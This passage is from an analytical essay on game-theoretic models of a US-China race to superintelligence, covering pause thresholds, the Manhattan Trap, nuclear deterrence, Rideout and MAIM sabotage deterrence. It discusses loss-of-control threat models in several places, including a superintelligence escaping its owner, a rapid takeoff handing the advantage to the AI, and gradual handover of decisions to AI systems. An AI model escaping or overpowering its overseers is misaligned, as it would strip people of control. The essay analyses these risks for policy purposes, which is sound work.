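Four outcomes are possible. Both states pause in "Safe Harmony" and both race in "Preemption". In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. "Trust" is the stag hunt from the last section.

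For a worked example, take s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. B is then 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. The part of the formula in front of L or F comes to about 5.18 in the first two thresholds and 19.73 in the other two. At parity F and L are both 0.5, so each state pauses alongside a paused rival if C is at least 5.18 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and pauses alone if C is at least 19.73 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. The same sums for larger gaps give this table of the lowest C at which each state pauses:

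| Gap | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.3 | −0.75 | 3.93 | −0.06 | 17.79 |

Now let C = 2. Winning by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, and losing to a racing rival is worth −0.30.

When the rivals are level, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each state. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, but racing is then worth only 0.45, so a mutual pause is stable. It still requires trust, because if the rival races, a state gets 0.13 by racing and −0.06 by pausing. Pausing is the better choice only if the state is at least about 79% sure that its rival will pause too.

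With a gap of 0.1, the two states no longer both pause. The laggard has a 27% chance of winning if both pause and a 62% chance if it races alone, so racing alone raises its payoff from 0.27 to 0.34. The frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but against a racing laggard it gets 0.32 by racing and only 0.19 by pausing, so it races too. Both states are worse off than if they had both paused.

When the gap is 0.3, the frontrunner pauses whether or not the laggard races. Pausing alone cuts its chance of winning from 95% to 82%, but raises its payoff from 0.51 to 0.76. The laggard keeps racing because it prefers an 18% chance of a risky win to a 5% chance of a safe one. The overall risk of catastrophe is 15% if both race, but just under 3% if only the laggard does, because the laggard would have to win and then lose control.

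With these numbers, a small lead is worse than none. Trust can sustain a pause by both states when the gap between them is below about 0.03. Both race when the gap is between about 0.03 and 0.17, and only the frontrunner pauses when it is larger.

Greater fear changes this pattern. At C = 5 and a gap of 0.1, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because 5 is above its threshold of 4.31. The laggard can work this out and prefers to pause if the frontrunner does, so both pause without having to trust each other. The same is true at a gap of 0.3. If both states are frightened enough, a lead can make a mutual pause easier to reach than between equals.

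A larger role for luck also encourages pausing. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, speed matters less, and both states pause at C = 2 whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.3.

### Why pausing alone can make sense here

In the RAND model, the shared danger cancels out once a rival has started to race, but in Roussel's model the danger comes from the winner's system. A state that pauses removes that danger whenever it wins, because its system is then safe. This is a large benefit to a frontrunner that wins 82% of the time, but a much smaller one to a laggard, which would need a C of almost 18 to pause alone at a gap of 0.3.

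The argument depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in their equations a paused state can still win, and one of the two states gets superintelligence even if both pause. This makes their pause closer to a slow, careful programme than to a moratorium. They also assume that the careful programme removes all the risk, which no developer can promise today.

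A careful programme doesn't have to remove all of the risk. In the example with a gap of 0.3, suppose it slows the frontrunner by the same amount but leaves some chance of losing control. Going slowly is still better for the frontrunner if that chance is at most about 10%, compared with 15% for racing. If researchers don't know how to use the extra time and the risk stays at 15%, pausing only makes the frontrunner more likely to lose the race.

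### Can a lead be spent on safety?

Aschenbrenner's case for racing rests on a similar idea. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead" over China, partly so that they can "cash in" some of it for safety. Controlling a superintelligence might require pausing for six months at a critical moment. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all". Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, rather than seek a treaty between close rivals. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs.

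Roussel's model supports much of this. In the model, a frontrunner chooses safety when its lead is large but often doesn't when its lead is small. The proposed deal could also work in principle, if the laggard believed the promise. At a gap of 0.3 and C = 2, the laggard stops racing if W falls from 1 to about 0.6, which means coming second must be worth about 40% as much as winning.

The weak point is that the model assumes a lead, whereas Aschenbrenner's frontrunner has to build one and defend it against a rival that is trying to catch up. Two equal states at C = 2 could both keep to a pause if they trusted each other. If one of them tried to pull ahead instead, it would have to pass through the range of small gaps in which both race. It might never gain a large enough lead to leave that range, particularly if the rival steals its methods, which Aschenbrenner considers likely unless American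 laboratories greatly improve their security.

The frontrunner also has to know how far ahead it is. A state with a lead of 0.3 that believes its lead is 0.1 will race, much as the United States rushed to build missiles when it was not behind. Aschenbrenner's advice to assume a "full-throated" Chinese effort might be prudent for planning, but it would make an American government less willing to slow down for safety if it were ahead.

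How long a leader can pause before its rival catches up depends on how the rival makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a follower learns partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This would require about 81% of the follower's initial progress to come from copying. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would end well before the follower caught up in the first case, but after it had caught up in the second.

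Gan also finds that a leader can make the world less safe by slowing down at the wrong time. Two of the rules that reduced the leader's own risk raised the global risk when the follower kept racing, because they slowed the leader late in development and let the follower catch up when both systems were already very capable.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in these positions. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also earned more immediately. Each unsafe move raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead, a pattern that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. But the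 researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The clearest influence on players' choices was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe move.

The planned part of the experiment gives less reason to hope that fear will slow a race. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people took it. However, the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to a danger that rivals share.

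Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) suggest in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lead is safest when the rivalry is mild or the laggard is weak. In their model, the laggard in either case doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Aschenbrenner expects neither condition to hold. He describes the contest as a struggle for survival against a formidable opponent.

### More moves, more rivals and different fears

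In Roussel's model, states choose once and never react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two developers speed up or slow down at any time. Danger grows as the more advanced system moves further ahead of safety research, which improves at its own steady rate. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and if it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable.

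In this model, restraint means that the leader slows down or stops while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows. The leader gives up its entire lead because it expects the follower to show restraint after drawing level. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it may do better to race as well, though in one example racing is only slightly better (0.345 versus 0.340). A leader whose system is already far beyond what safety research can handle also keeps racing, because waiting would take too long. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind, but think their results might apply to the United States and China. They also find that moderate danger may not sustain restraint if developers can hide their newest systems for long, since a developer that cheats can then build a larger lead before anyone responds.

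An agreed pause also weakens over time. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a state that cheats can reach the pre-pause frontier. In the main example, a follower that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start needs less than 6 after two years. The inspections needed to deter cheating become more expensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the pause is worth. If inspections cost half as much, that point comes at about 32 months. The numbers are illustrative, but if the model is right, a lead that makes a pause safe in its first year may not do so in its third.

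Adding more rivals would probably make restraint harder. Roussel and colleagues expect this based on Armstrong's results. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that when enough companies compete, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A third state could also undermine an agreement between the United States and China to pause if it was close enough behind them to benefit from the pause.

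Roussel's model, like the RAND model, assumes that both states see the same danger. With a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner pauses at any C above zero, so if the two disagree about the danger, whether they race depends on the laggard's estimate of C. The laggard also pauses if it puts C at 5, but not if it puts C at 2. An American government with a large lead might therefore gain more by convincing China of the danger than by becoming more worried itself.

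Finally, the model leaves out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president's party has to think about the next election, which may come long before a pause shows any benefit. They cite polls as a sign that people increasingly fear losing control, but their equations don't include any effect of voters' fears on government decisions.

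## Whether losing the race would be as bad as feared

Every model of a race needs a number for how much worse losing is than winning, and modellers mostly assume one. People who favour racing think the gap is very large. During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning they would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who would prefer to deter a race, warn that the same reasoning could lead officials to accept a serious risk of losing control of a superintelligence rather than fall behind a rival.

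Katzke and Futerman (2024) illustrate this reasoning with numbers in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human extinction at stake. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that cares above all about its own survival considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, so it builds the superintelligence because 10% is the lower risk.

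A little algebra shows which beliefs the example depends on. Let p be the chance that the United States loses control of its system, and q the chance that China builds one if the United States doesn't. Let k be the chance that China then loses control, and r how bad domination is compared with extinction, so that r = 1 means equally bad. If the first superintelligence settles the matter, and if we ignore the benefits of winning, building is better than waiting when

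p < q × (k + (1 − k) × r).

When r = 1, the inequality is 10% < 20%. If k is 10%, building is still the better choice as long as r is above about 0.44. The case for racing therefore holds only if the winner could dominate the loser and would probably control what it built, and if the rival would probably go ahead if left alone.

### Could the winner disarm a nuclear power?

Some arguments for racing openly express the hope of dominating. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and achieve an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell. The fear of being dominated rests on the same belief that the winner could dominate the others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because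 AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power between nations.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved military power too suddenly for rivals to match, most likely by speeding up its own development. It would also have to remove a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate. The owner could try to destroy or disable the rival's weapons before launch, or build defences that stopped nearly all of them afterwards.

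James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI of any kind could reliably do either. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation against the real target. If a rival had 200 weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. At 99.9% each, it would be about 82%.

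This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails separately. A cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once, which probably makes it the more worrying threat. Fearon answers that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more thoroughly. Disabled communications would also recover eventually, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be the main problem in that case.

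Missile defence looks harder still. A rival could add decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean.

Fearon argues more broadly that nuclear weapons let a weak state hurt a strong one without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A superintelligence that made the American economy several times larger would do little to change North Korea's position, and presumably even less to change China's.

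The best objection is that a superintelligence might compress decades of weapons progress into months and leave rivals too little time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that deterrence survived the missile age because each part of the modern missile arrived slowly enough for rivals to adjust. If the United States had suddenly acquired a complete intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines at sea, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

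Fearon accepts that delays matter, but many of his countermeasures don't require advanced AI, and a worried state could start on them now. It could disconnect its command systems, spread out its launchers or, in one suggestion he passes on, put missile submarines in large inland lakes. He also thinks few leaders would see enough to gain from a first strike to accept the risk, even if their chances of success improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

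This is all uncertain, because nobody can test the defences against a superintelligence either. Doubt about whether an attack would succeed should deter the attacker, but a defender unsure of surviving may still dread coming second. Governments could therefore race even if Fearon is right about what a superintelligence can do.

Even on Fearon's account, losing the race would do harm. A state with better targeting and cyber weapons might win a war over territory that its rival cares about but would not risk its own cities for. He mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Defeat there would be serious, but the United States would remain independent. If r is 0.2 instead of 1 and the other numbers stay the same, the United States should accept at most a 5.6% chance of losing control, so a 10% chance is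 too high to justify building.

Some people will think 0.2 is far too low, and others will think it is too high because extinction is so much worse than any defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton took the second view during the Second World War. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test that might ignite the atmosphere.

### Would a lead last?

The winner also needs to stay far enough ahead to overpower its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest viewing AI development as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but it is less obvious that it could overpower one at level 29. If no single step is decisive, the first country to build AGI gains very little until it is well ahead of the next country.

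Rivals can make a lead hard to keep by stealing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined effort by a major state. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that stole a finished model could close most of the gap at once if it had the skill to run and improve the model.

The country that is behind may not even need to break into the leader's systems to copy its models' capabilities. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes how Chinese developers have gained unauthorised access to American models and extracted their capabilities through adversarial distillation. The developer collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, which is usually much cheaper than discovering the same methods from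 scratch.

Better security could stop some of this, but Katzke and Futerman think it would create a different danger. The United States won't gain a decisive lead while China can steal its progress, but if China can't steal it and believes the lead will be decisive, China has more reason to attack the project.

A country also has to turn a superintelligence's designs into weapons. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. The country would still have to build factories, settle thousands of production details and teach its army to use the drones. At each stage, people disagree, protect their budgets and withhold information from one another. Fearon suspects that whichever country can reorganise its defence industry will benefit most militarily, and that ability may depend more on its government than on its AI.

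This is persuasive for the first few years of AGI, but less so for a superintelligence that can run factories with robots and needs little human cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that improvements in algorithms might compound fast enough to produce a large lead. But they argue that such a rapid takeoff would also make it harder for any government to remain in control, so the advantage might go to the AI rather than to the government that supposedly owned it.

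Economists have a similar disagreement about whether an early lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view that rivals would invest and imitate until the advantage wore away, and another that AGI would let the leader entrench its position and permanently limit its rival's ability to compete. The report's model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and their hardware. Some versions add a gap in capital. RAND built the model to find out when these gaps reinforce one another. For example, a country with a better AI model but fewer chips might be unable to use its advantage widely enough to keep it.

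Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2026, applies this kind of question to geopolitical power as a whole. It describes ways Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. By contrast, in most of the formal models, the race ends when somebody builds AGI and the winner collects a fixed prize. If power can keep shifting, a country could be first and still handle its advantage badly, and a country that came second would have further chances to recover.

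### The Manhattan Trap

But if a superintelligence really could overpower the armed forces of a nuclear state, as advocates of racing believe, it could also overpower its owner's. This is the centre of Katzke and Futerman's argument, which they call the Manhattan Trap after the American project to build the atomic bomb. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They accept the assumptions behind racing and argue that they make it dangerous.

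They argue that a system able to defeat a great power would do catastrophic harm if it escaped control, and would also be more likely to escape. It could give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control each new version. Methods that worked on one version might fail on the next. A race increases the risk by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

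The second of these points weakens the case for racing more. An escaped superintelligence would do equal harm whoever built it, so a government can base its choice between building first and letting its rival do so on how likely escape is in each case, but not on the size of the harm alone. If haste raises the American risk from 10% to 25%, building is worse than waiting, which carries a 20% risk, even for someone who thinks domination is as bad as extinction.

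Fearon thinks that if AI could give its owner godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no safeguard could make even one's own government trustworthy enough to hold them. Katzke and Futerman agree that a successful project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, an agency or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts as over China. Racing would probably also require secrecy, which would give the public less chance to object. These risks make the difference between an American and a Chinese victory smaller for Americans who value their democracy, though they don't make the two equally bad.

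The best reply is that somebody may build a superintelligence anyway, and a careful winner is safer than a careless one. The algebra supports this. If r is 0.2 and each side has a 10% risk of losing control, the United States should wait, because the highest risk it should accept is 5.6%. If China's risk is 50% instead, that limit rises to 12%, and the United States should build. It can reach this conclusion without fearing Chinese rule very much, as long as it thinks China is reckless.

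But racing makes the frontrunner less careful, which weakens the argument that it should race because it is the more careful side. In the same example, waiting would again be better if hurrying raised the American risk from 10% to 15%. The frontrunner also has to be right about its rival, and as the saviour premium showed, both sides can believe they are the careful one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in more detail how a race weakens safety work. Much of that work is testing whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails. Speed also leaves less time to learn. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

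Advocates of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing down would also delay solutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and that an AI that could do a safety researcher's work might be very valuable. But these are reasons to spend a long time with each strong model, which a race prevents.

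They add that other dangers would remain even if the technical problem were solved. A malicious group could seize a superintelligence that obeys orders perfectly. Competition could also lead people to hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people had little say, even if no system ever rebelled. Governments and voters would have to deal with these dangers, and laws and institutions change slowly.

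A frontrunner worried about a reckless rival can also try to make the rival less reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend that states cooperate on safety techniques even if they agree on nothing else. In the example above, the United States would no longer have a reason to build if it shared a method that cut China's risk of losing control from 50% to 10%. But it would have to trust that the method didn't also make China's systems much more capable, and some methods improve both safety and capability.

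### Will the rival race whatever happens?

The belief that a rival will race regardless can outweigh almost every other consideration. If China were certain to build a superintelligence, and Chinese domination were as bad as extinction, the United States should build one even with a 90% chance of losing control of it. Few people would defend this conclusion, but it follows from the two beliefs that advocates of racing often state most confidently.

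Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what, a situation they think is unrealistic. When they wrote, governments had put relatively little money into cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and developers released many of their best models for anyone to download. They thought rivals in a real race would be unlikely to behave this way. Some of this evidence may already be out of date. A later section covers whether China is racing now.

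They also argue that a country's own behaviour changes the odds. If the United States announces that it must win, China has more reason to believe that it must win too, and may conclude that restraint is impossible. The prediction that China will race could then come true because Americans acted on it. In the opening example, the chance that China would build was fixed at 20%. If American restraint, with inspections, would reduce it to 5%, waiting would be half as risky as building. If years of American racing had already raised it to 40%, the case for building would look much stronger, but the United States would have created much of the danger itself.

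Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables are less convincing than this argument. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a mutual race is worth 2, and a side that races alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because racing is dangerous, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers a country never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. A government that had any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case against racing therefore depends on their claims that cooperation brings further benefits and that a government can influence what its rival does.

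How much the fear of losing influences each side depends partly on whether it can see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the Manhattan Trap argument, argues that intelligence agencies should be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work by the huge computing clusters, power supplies and movements of researchers it would need. This is hard to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's view that civilian and military AI often look identical. If ordinary companies reach superintelligence by building ever larger commercial models, there may be no separate project to find.

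The article argues more convincingly that inspections can be imperfect if both sides strongly prefer not to race, because each can then tolerate some uncertainty about the other. This agrees with the RAND game, in which a country that feared the shared danger more needed less trust in its rival. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that avoiding a race may be hard if AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage and states cannot agree to cooperate.

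### Preparing to come second

A government could also try to make losing less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for the United States. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. In the Cold War, missile submarines and hardened silos made a surprise attack less attractive because the victim could still retaliate. They also gave each side less reason to launch its weapons at the first sign of an attack.

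Frelinger and Mueller want a similar approach to AI. The United States would make its AI industry resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less, and would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or restrict the pace of progress.

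This strategy lowers r, the harm from a rival's victory in the algebra above. The United States could begin without a treaty, and without knowing whether China was racing or how far ahead it was. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, much of the work is strengthening forces that already exist. The strategy would also help calm the fear that remains even when a decisive advantage is unlikely, because a leader who expects to survive losing the race has less reason to take risks to win.

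Others at RAND have similar ideas. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive AI strategy, because a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still outperform the winner over a longer period. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive attack.

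Rideout, like other defences, may look to a rival like preparation for an attack. If the United States learned to block China's AI-enabled weapons while keeping its own, China might feel less secure and speed up its AI development. Measures that only make the United States more resilient, such as spare data centres and disconnected command systems, would probably cause less alarm than a shield that also weakened China's ability to retaliate.

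Rideout also protects much better against a rival's controlled system than against one that has escaped. Suppose the United States prepared so well that coming second did it no harm, so that r was zero. With a 20% chance that China builds a superintelligence and a 10% chance that it then loses control, a 2% chance of catastrophe would remain. If China were certain to build one, the chance of catastrophe would be 10%. Stronger networks and spare capacity might help against a runaway AI of modest ability, but there is little reason to expect them to stop one that could defeat a great power. And because Rideout doesn't restrict the pace of progress, the United States could follow it faithfully and still lose control of its own system.

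## Whether the threat of sabotage deters a race

Unlike resilience, sabotage might slow a rival's project. If the threat of it were believable enough, a state might hold back without anyone attacking. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on this threat with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

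In this argument, a state that is behind sees its rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival may gain a decisive advantage if it keeps control of the system, and the system endangers everyone if it doesn't, so the state that is behind has a reason to stop the project either way. It could begin with secret interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally strike data centres, giving the rival a chance to back down at each stage. A rival that foresees this should decide not to bid for dominance.

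In the games described earlier, a laggard that feared losing could only speed up, but one that can threaten sabotage can slow the frontrunner instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence therefore slows both sides, unlike a race, which speeds them up.

MAIM is partly a prediction that great powers will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. It is also advice on making these threats safer by discussing where the limits lie, building data centres away from cities, allowing inspections and not fortifying projects so heavily that rivals panic. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) presents MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint more reliably.

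### Retaliation and pre-emption

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has several features that MAIM lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and will almost certainly have weapons left to fire back that the attacker cannot stop. Both sides understand this, and nuclear weapons do not launch themselves. Progress in AI, by contrast, is gradual and hard to see, and nobody knows how well an attack on an AI project would work.

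Tan gives a formula for the nuclear case. Suppose that a first strike costs 1 to mount, has a probability π of disarming the victim, and brings the attacker a loss of D if it fails. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(1 + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If π is 50% and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,002. If π falls to 10%, retaliation is more certain and the prize must be worth more than 9,010, so deterrence is stronger. Tan's AGI race lacks this deterrent because the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser cannot retaliate.

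Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They say it relies on pre-emption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state that acts before its rival finishes doesn't need weapons that can survive defeat. They also argue that the threat of sabotage deters states even if no one can tell who carried it out, because a state still risks losing its project.

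This answers two of the objections but makes a third more serious. A state that pre-empts is acting on a forecast of what a rival's system will be able to do, perhaps months from now, rather than responding to an attack that has already happened. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAIM needs both sides to be ready to strike first, whereas the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could do so without suffering retaliation.

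### Seeing the danger in time

Satellites can find large data centres, and trade records may show who is buying chips. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that data centres and chip purchases are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms or more efficient ways to learn from data can matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed much less money and equipment than comparable American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

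A state that watches a rival can miss a real breakthrough or mistakenly detect one. False alarms could easily be the more common mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that the intelligence service raises the alarm 90% of the time when the rival is close and 10% of the time when it isn't. An alarm is correct only about 32% of the time, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that wasn't close.

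A state considering sabotage could wait for better evidence, but Arnold thinks a breakthrough might come too fast for that. Each side would also know that the other was considering an attack, which gives both a reason to strike first. More spying may make matters worse, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got can often steal its methods too, and the rival has a strong reason to spread false information about its progress.

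Hendrycks and Khoja expect the move from automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also say that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true if frightened states would attack even without it. But Mazarr, writing in early 2026, saw little sign that either Washington or Beijing was considering such attacks. If he is right, a doctrine of pre-emption could lead states to attack over false alarms that would otherwise have led them to spend more.

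### Where to draw the line

Deterrence normally needs a red line, an act that the other side knows will bring a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing it at an intelligence recursion, their term for a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people.

In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis thinks this line comes much too late. By the time one state crosses it, its rival may have almost no time left to respond. A state can also approach the line by "salami slicing", taking many small steps that each seem too minor to justify a war. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work grows with each model. METR, an outside reviewer working with Anthropic's own report, could say only that the company's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A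 foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

Developers don't always know what their models can do, either. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, even if no one intended it, and its abilities can grow after training as people find new ways to use it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where the threshold lies. They add that a state can use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if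 it knew that its aircraft would never be shot down.

These examples show that a line can be vague, but they involve events everyone can see, such as a failed power grid or an aircraft over Estonia. A training run that has become too dangerous may look like the one before it. A better answer to salami slicing is Abecassis's own proposal to draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which inspectors could monitor far more easily. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI and accept limits well before the danger was obvious.

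Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't see what its rival is doing, and so can't credibly threaten to respond to it. The state could threaten something else that the rival values, but that would be blackmail with little precedent, and the rival might well resist.

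### Delay is not defeat

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, the threat that an act will fail, from deterrence by punishment, the threat that it will do the actor more harm than good even if it succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly denial, and he doubts that it can prevent very much. Developers can start again from saved earlier versions of their models. The Stuxnet computer worm, used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which continued more slowly.

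Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers, made a related objection in 2025. They argued that a state loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this objection is. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 1, and nobody else will build one if this state holds back. If losing the project is the only penalty, the attempt is worth making unless sabotage would succeed more than 99% of the time. If a failed attempt also brings a punishment worth 100, sabotage that succeeds about 50% of the time is enough to deter it. But a punishment on that scale would probably mean war, or something close to it.

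The threat of sabotage more easily deters a state that fears losing control of its own system. If the state sees a 50% chance of losing control and counts that as a loss of 90, the finished system is worth only 5 to it on average. Sabotage that works 80% of the time would then be enough to deter it, without any further punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be more effective than the critics suppose. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily, and its supply chains are fragile. Security at most laboratories was very lax when they wrote, and fixing it would take time and money away from research. So even a state that raced despite the threat would have to slow down to protect itself.

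A delay may also be all that the laggard needs. The gap between the two countries' AI puts the laggard in danger, and if it is six months behind, a six-month delay could let it catch up. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out that stealing a model can serve the same purpose as sabotage, because it also narrows the gap. This makes denial more useful than Abecassis allows, though the laggard might have to repeat the attack whenever the frontrunner pulled ahead again.

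The frontrunner would become harder to sabotage with each attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI projects may become so resistant to cyberattack and covert interference that rivals could threaten them only with missiles. They consider this dangerously unstable because the laggard would have no mild way to object.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

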